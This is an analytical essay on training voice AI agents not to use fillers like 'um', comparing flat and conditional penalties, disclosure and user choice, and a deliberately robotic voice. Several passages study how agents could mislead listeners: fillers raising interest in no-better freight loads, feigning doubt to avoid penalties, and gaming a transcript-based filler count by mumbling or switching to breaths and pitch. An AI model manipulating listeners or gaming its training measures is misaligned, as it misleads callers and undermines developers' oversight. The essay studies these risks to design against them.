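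| Fillers per 100 words | No penalty | Flat penalty | Conditional penalty, agent sure | Conditional penalty, agent unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Training favours the highest reward in each column. With no penalty, the agent learns to use three fillers. With the flat penalty, it learns to use one, whether or not it is sure. With the conditional penalty, it uses none when it is sure and three when it isn't. Either penalty works only if λ is greater than 0.1, the amount each filler adds to the reward through listeners' liking.

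The difference matters to a caller deciding which answers to check. Suppose the agent is sure of 80% of its answers, and that 10% of those are wrong, along with half of the rest. Overall, 18% of its answers are wrong. Under the flat penalty, sure and unsure answers sound alike, so the caller can't tell from the delivery which are more likely to be wrong. Under the conditional penalty, half of the hesitant answers are wrong, compared with a tenth of the fluent ones.

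The conditional penalty doesn't limit hesitation when the agent is unsure, so a developer might apply both. In this example, the agent would then use no fillers when sure and one when unsure.

### Arguments over a flat penalty

The result of a flat penalty is easy to check, because anyone with a recording can count the fillers. The developer doesn't have to know how sure the model was or why it said "um". The penalty also limits influence unrelated to what the agent is offering. In Xu and colleagues' freight experiment, fillers raised drivers' interest by 12 to 20 percentage points although the loads were no better.

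But fillers can help an agent keep its turn, and they may help listeners remember more. Dinkar and colleagues describe an experiment in which fillers improved people's recall of what a speaker said, while coughs of the same length made it worse. That benefit may not carry over to machines, since Dall and colleagues found that synthetic disfluencies lacked another advantage of real ones.

The allowed rate of fillers leaves room for some of these uses, but the evidence, including Conrad and colleagues' survey calls, doesn't show what that rate should be. An agent could also keep its turn by saying "one moment", which a filler counter wouldn't count.

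Some agents should hesitate a lot. In *Humane Speech Synthesis through Zero-Shot Emotion and Disfluency Generation*, Chaudhury, Godbole and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play an anxious patient so that nursing students could practise talking to someone with a substance use disorder. A calm, fluent patient would be poor practice. Hassan and colleagues mention a similar use, training professionals to interview children who may have suffered abuse.

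Chaudhury and colleagues produced these hesitations without extra training. Their prompt asked for "some human-like filler words" and occasional repeated words, and software turned the written hesitations into sound. A business could write a similar prompt for a sales agent. A penalty in training would therefore change the default voice, but would not necessarily stop companies that build on it from adding hesitations.

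A penalty on "um" may also teach a voice to hesitate in ways the developer doesn't count. If listeners like a voice that seems to be thinking, training could produce the same impression with a breath or a rising pitch. For Bellinghausen and colleagues' robot, a strong rise in pitch lowered ratings of certainty 85% as much as "äh" did. No experiment described here has tested whether penalising fillers has this effect, but the unwanted mouth clicks in *RRPO* show that a voice can learn sounds nobody planned to reward.

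The filler count is another weak point. Lu and colleagues needed a special prompt to stop their transcription software, Whisper, from leaving out "um" and "uh". If the penalty relied on a transcript that missed quiet fillers, the agent could learn to mumble them. People would have to check samples by ear, and measure breaths and pitch before and after training.

A flat penalty would be the best choice if the proposed trial found that hearing "um" made listeners accept more answers, both right and wrong, and didn't help them even when it came mainly before errors. The developer would also have to show that, after training, the effect on listeners had shrunk along with the number of "ums".

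### Hesitating only when there is doubt

Penalising these cues in every answer makes a doubtful answer sound almost as sure as a good one. In *Embrace your incompetence!*, Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022) argue that most synthetic voices already have this fault. People's speech contains many signs that they may be wrong, but designers remove them from machines. Without these signs, listeners assume the system is competent and feel let down when it makes a mistake.

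Becker and colleagues describe voice systems that could do little more than answer simple questions. Current systems can do more, but the argument still applies to any voice that sounds surer than its accuracy justifies. It is also one possible explanation for the result of Jacka and colleagues' naming game.

Becker and colleagues would also let machines express embarrassment. That is harder to defend, because a developer can test whether an answer is likely to be wrong but has no comparable test for whether a machine is embarrassed.

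In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that language models have to imitate people to some degree if the doubt they express in words is to be easy to understand. They cite research in which speakers who had hedged kept more credibility than confident speakers after listeners learned they were wrong.

Imitating people would not be enough to make a model's hesitation honest, however. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, and do so more with a manager or a teacher. A model that copied them would learn to hesitate even when it was not uncertain. A conditional penalty is meant to remove only that kind of hesitation.

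It can do so only if the developer has a good measure of the model's doubt. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial language models and found calibration errors (gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of up to 44%. In some cases, confident wording was associated with wrong answers. If a developer relied on such stated confidence, the agent would learn to give some wrong answers without hesitating.

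The model might also learn to report doubt it doesn't have, to avoid the penalty for fillers. Developers can avoid both problems by basing the penalty on results. They can ask many questions with known answers, record how often the model gets each kind right, and count an "um" as misleading when it comes before an answer to a kind of question the model nearly always gets right. For delays, they can use the system's log of when a search began and ended. In a system such as GPT-Live, the larger model would also have to pass its confidence to the model that speaks.

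Callers would still have to guess whether a permitted "um" meant doubt or delay. In the earlier example, half of the hesitant answers were wrong. Suppose search delays also make the agent hesitate before a quarter of the answers it is sure of. Hesitant answers then make up 40% of the total, and only 30% of them are wrong. A developer could keep the signal clearer by reserving "um" for doubt and having the agent say "I'm looking that up" during a wait.

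Words may also express doubt better. Becker and colleagues cite research in which words such as "well" made a synthetic voice sound more uncertain than changes in prosody did, and combining the two had the largest effect. Words can be vague, though. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. But a caller who hears "I'm not sure about the platform" at least knows which part of the answer to check.

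The trial would support a conditional penalty if hearing "um" mainly before errors made listeners less likely to accept wrong answers, without making them much less likely to accept correct ones. It would also need a group that hears a short spoken warning instead. If the warning worked better, developers would have little reason to keep the "um".

### Disclosure and choice

Developers could instead leave the cues alone, say clearly that the speaker is an AI, and let people choose how it talks. *HiPLEX* (2026), a paper on full-duplex models, notes that some people find constant acknowledgement intrusive while others enjoy fast exchanges with frequent overlap. It suggests settings for how often the agent gives backchannels and how readily it starts talking. Users could also tell the agent, "let me finish my thoughts".

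This would correct a weakness of ordinary preference training, which gives everyone the voice that wins most comparisons. In the earlier example, people who preferred the reply without an "um" could have it. *HiPLEX* notes that developers would need to collect training data from people with different preferences and test whether the model follows each setting.

Supporters can also argue that imitation is harmless when it misleads no one. A nursing student knows that the virtual patient isn't ill, and someone who asks for a bedtime story in a sleepy voice doesn't think the machine is tired. Penalising the cues in training would make these uses worse without protecting anyone.

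But a caller who knows that the agent is software may still misread its cues, for example by assuming that "hmm" means it is checking the calendar. In the freight experiment, human-sounding cues still raised drivers' interest after disclosure.

Letting users choose a voice also helps only those who are offered the choice. ChatGPT users can pick a calmer voice, but when a company phones someone, the company picks the voice. Even if the call offered other voices, few people would change the setting during a two-minute call about a delivery. Users may also choose badly, because the voice they enjoy most could be the one whose mistakes they are least likely to notice.

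Disclosure and choice would be enough, without a training penalty, if telling listeners that the voice is an AI removed most of a cue's effect on how often they accept wrong answers. To test the effect of choice, researchers could let some listeners pick a voice and assign the others one at random. If those who picked a hesitant voice accepted more wrong answers than those assigned a fluent one, that would suggest disclosure and choice are not enough.

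### A deliberately robotic voice

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, an early 2025 piece on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that every talking AI pass its speech through a ring modulator, so that people can recognise a machine from its sound alone. The same device gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices.

A ring modulator makes a voice sound metallic and buzzing by multiplying it by a steady tone. For example, a 30-hertz tone turns a 200-hertz part of the voice into 170 and 230 hertz. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz and an effect of at least 20%. At 20%, most of the original voice remains. The change needs no training because software can apply it to finished speech, and they produced their samples with a 50-line program.

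The best argument for modulating an AI agent's voice is that the signal lasts for the whole call. A person can miss a spoken notice, forget it or join the conversation late, but even a second of modulated speech would reveal that the speaker is a machine. Modulation also works in any language and doesn't restrict what the agent can say.

Several readers of Schneier's blog thought the samples sounded like a bad connection rather than a robot. A reader with imperfect hearing could barely understand the strongest sample, although according to the essay the effect leaves speech intelligible. A few comments are weaker evidence than a listening test, but confusion with a bad connection is plausible on telephone calls, where people already hear distorted voices and blame the line. One reader suggested making the voice less expressive instead.

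Schneier and Raghavan accept that criminals would ignore the rule, but they expect most synthetic speech to come from major companies' services, so the rule would still achieve something. However, if people learn that synthetic voices buzz, they may take a scammer's synthetic voice without the buzz as proof that a person is calling.

A robotic sound also only helps listeners tell that the speaker is an AI. The agent could still say "um" before an answer it was sure of, and listeners might hear doubt, as they did with Bellinghausen and colleagues' robot. A robotic sound might not make people more cautious either. In Torre and colleagues' investment game, players trusted a robot with a flat, filtered voice about as much as one with a natural voice. In the EU, a company would have to disclose the AI in words even if it sounded robotic.

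The proposal would have support if studies found both that people agree to more when they mistake an agent for a person and that spoken notices often fail to prevent the mistake. Researchers would then need to show that modulation prevents it without making calls harder to follow, especially for people with hearing loss.
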